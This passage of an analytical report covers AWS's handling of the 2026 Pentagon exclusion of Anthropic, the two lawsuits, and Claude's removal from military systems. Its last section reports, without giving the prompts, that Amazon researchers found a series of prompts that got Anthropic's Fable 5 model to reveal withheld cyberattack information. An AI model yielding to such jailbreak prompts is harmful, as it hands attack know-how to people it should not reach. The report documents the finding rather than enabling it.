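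The district court's account confirms only part of the story. Lin described the Anthropic executive's question without naming Palantir or Maduro. She noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. So Anthropic's denial could be accurate if the question was technical.

Michael wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" the use, and Anthropic did not object to it. This weakens the claim that the raid breached Anthropic's rules, but it also shows how much those rules had changed from the examples of June 2024.

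It is unclear how well Anthropic can judge the matter. In *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro*, Fox News cited a source who said the company had "visibility" into classified use and was confident that all of it complied with the policy. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so the source may have meant that partners such as Palantir kept it informed. In that case, its confidence depended on what they chose to report.

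AWS's part in these operations is even less clear. It hosted Claude for Palantir's secret-level system, so it could plausibly have hosted Maven's version too. But CSIS and Klare do not identify the cloud that Maven used, and Axios did not connect AWS to the Maduro raid.

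## What AWS did when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

AWS said little about how the military used Claude. It had to say more in March 2026, when the Department of War excluded Anthropic and told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department wanted Claude available to its staff and contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. AWS offered such services, so it presumably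 faced the same demand, but it could not waive Anthropic's rules.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since using the Act would imply that the military needed a company the department was calling a danger to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

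The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About 90 minutes later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

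### The threat to AWS

In his post, Hegseth also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Few companies had more to lose than AWS, which was a military contractor, hosted Claude and owned shares in Anthropic.

The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban* reports that Amazon served more than 11,000 government agencies and had won billions of dollars in federal contracts. Anthropic, meanwhile, planned to use about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips at an $11 billion data center campus that AWS had developed for it. If Hegseth meant what he wrote, AWS would have had to give up either its government business or its business with Anthropic.

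The order was also hard to carry out. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, but Claude reached the department through contractors, so the service would presumably have stopped if they had all cut ties with Anthropic at once. Anthropic raised a similar contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

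Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published the same day, interpreted the law much more narrowly, saying it could stop contractors from using Claude on Department of War contracts but could not restrict their work for other customers. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal notice matched this interpretation. The government eventually conceded in court that Hegseth's wider ban had no statutory basis.

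AWS could not count on that concession in March. Judge Lin pointed out that the department could enforce the ban without a formal penalty, by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. At a hearing that month, the government's lawyers had refused to accept a court order blocking the ban.

Even the narrow reading left difficult cases. The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers cloud services and much other information technology. Under that law's regulations, a designation applies to anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Four trade associations complained in the brief that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work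 done with Claude's help. For instance, a cloud company might not know whether it could still sell the Pentagon a storage service if its engineers had used Claude to write some of the code.

### AWS's response

On Friday 6 March, an AWS spokesperson said that customers and partners could keep using Claude for all work "not associated with the Department of War". For the department's work, AWS would help them move to "alternatives running on AWS".

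Google and Microsoft took the same position as AWS. Microsoft spoke first, telling CNN on Thursday that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could remain in its products for everyone except the department. On Friday, Google said it understood that it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, according to QOSHE's *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). The three companies gave their assurances through spokespeople and published no statements of their own, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

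Unlike Microsoft, AWS gave no legal reason, but it offered military customers alternatives to Claude. It repeated the offer on 10 March, referring to "alternative models" on its cloud (Lamba, 2026, *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*). AWS did not criticize the Pentagon, defend Anthropic's limits or name a replacement model in either statement.

The first half of AWS's answer may have mattered more to its business than the second. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and many of them had nothing to do with the military. AWS needed to persuade such customers that they could safely keep buying Claude.

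AWS's answer was also bold, because it excluded only the Department of War when Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies were already cutting off access, so AWS was still offering Claude to customers whose own leaders had forbidden it. Three weeks later, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, which made AWS's position much easier to defend.

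AWS's response also depended on its hosting many models. Suppose a contractor has used Bedrock to build a tool that summarizes aircraft maintenance records for the Air Force. The records, staff accounts and security controls are all on AWS. To remove Claude, the contractor switches the tool to another model, rewrites the prompts that the new model handles badly, and tests the results again. This could take weeks, but moving everything to another cloud would take far longer. AWS then collects a fee on the replacement instead of on Claude.

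That works only if AWS has a good enough alternative approved for the same classification level. When Bedrock reached AWS's Top Secret cloud, Claude was the only model it offered there that could write text. AWS may well have added others by March 2026, but a customer who found none suitable would have had a reason to try Microsoft or Google.

AWS could not eliminate the whole loss. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and Amazon owned part of Anthropic. Amazon still bought more Anthropic stock that spring.

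### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the department had used two laws. Lin's court in California handled the case under the older, narrower law, and the D.C. Circuit handled the one under the 2018 law.

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In that ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) observed that Hegseth's ban would disqualify a defense contractor for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The department remained free to stop buying Claude.

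The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, partly because it did not want judges to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

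The courts disagreed most sharply about motive. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Lin relied on Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and on an official memorandum that cited the company's hostility in the press. She also noted that the department's negotiator had written on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The majority's finding explains well why the department stopped using Claude, but it explains much less well why Hegseth wanted every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, which was the greatest threat to AWS.

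For AWS, the two rulings together came out almost exactly where it had drawn the line in March.

| Work a customer does with Claude on AWS | Posts of 27 February | AWS on 6 March | After both rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | AWS to cut ties with Anthropic | Can continue | Can continue |
| Civilian agencies | To stop at once | Can continue | Can continue |
| Department of War contracts | To stop within six months | To move to other models | Not allowed |

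On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to the request, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for that prediction. Even if Anthropic won, the department could probably keep choosing other suppliers.

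Amazon and AWS had filed no brief in the D.C. case by mid-November. The docket listed briefs from former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. TechNet and three other associations came closest to speaking for AWS's industry, in a brief supporting Anthropic. They wrote that many of their members sold to the department and used Claude in their products, a description that fits AWS, and warned that companies would reconsider government work if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a finding about national security.

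Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the four trade groups, spoke of "substantial business uncertainty" after the April ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Members don't always agree with their trade group, so these arguments are weak evidence of what Amazon thought. Amazon had reason to keep quiet, because filing a brief in support of Anthropic would have put it in open conflict with a customer.

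### Removing Claude from military systems

Removing Claude took longer than the department had planned. Anthropic offered to supply its models at a nominal price, with help from its engineers, until the change was complete. Within days of the designation, some defense contractors told their employees to switch to OpenAI's models or other alternatives. But the military was using Claude in the war with Iran and could not simply turn it off.

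In September, after the 180 days had run out, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). He expected to move the rest by the end of the month. The remaining 10% may have been the hardest to move, since it makes sense to start with the simplest systems.

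In October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. Sankar also said Claude had been replaced. Days before the Pentagon's statement, sources had told the BBC that Claude was in Palantir's Maven system. These accounts can all be true if Palantir made the final switch in those few days, but they suggest Claude stayed in one of the military's most sensitive systems for at least a month after the deadline.

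It is unclear how much of the replacement work went to AWS. OpenAI was among the Pentagon's new suppliers, but the Pentagon did not say which cloud would run OpenAI's models for classified work. If they run on AWS, then AWS's promise of "alternatives running on AWS" cost it very little. If they run on a rival's cloud, AWS lost some of its Pentagon business as well as a supplier for it.

According to Constantin, a presidential memorandum in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. The rule may matter more to AWS than to Anthropic, which could not switch off a deployed model.

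### What AWS kept selling to the government

AWS continued to offer Claude in GovCloud and added Claude Opus 4.8 there in mid-2026. MeriTalk reported in April that civilian agencies could use Claude while the lawsuits continued. GovCloud also hosts work for the Department of War, so some of its customers could now use Claude and others could not. A contractor working for both civilian agencies and the Department of War would have to keep the two kinds of work separate.

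In June, AWS announced its Secret Cloud for Industry, which, judging by its name, is for companies that handle secret data. Many such companies would be working for the department and so could not use Claude on that work. AWS could still sell them the cloud and other companies' models.

The effect on the intelligence agencies is less clear. The designation does not cover the own contracts of agencies outside the department, such as the CIA. Other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), are part of the department. Yet Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. If the reports are right, the exclusion was less complete than Hegseth had made it sound. It is unclear whether the NSA got Mythos through AWS, or whether the CIA still gets Claude that way.

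### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

The best-documented intervention by an Amazon executive that year went against Anthropic. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with senior officials about Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found a series of prompts that got the model to give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold.

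The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or its underlying model, Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said its only option was to disable both models for everyone.

It is unclear how much of this Amazon intended. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and an Amazon spokesperson said governments often sought its advice on security risks. Amodei argued that the flaw was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks also denied that this was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

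Amazon had little obvious commercial reason to want a shutdown, which would hurt a company it partly owned and whose models it sold. It may simply have reported a flaw it thought was serious, without expecting officials to go so far.
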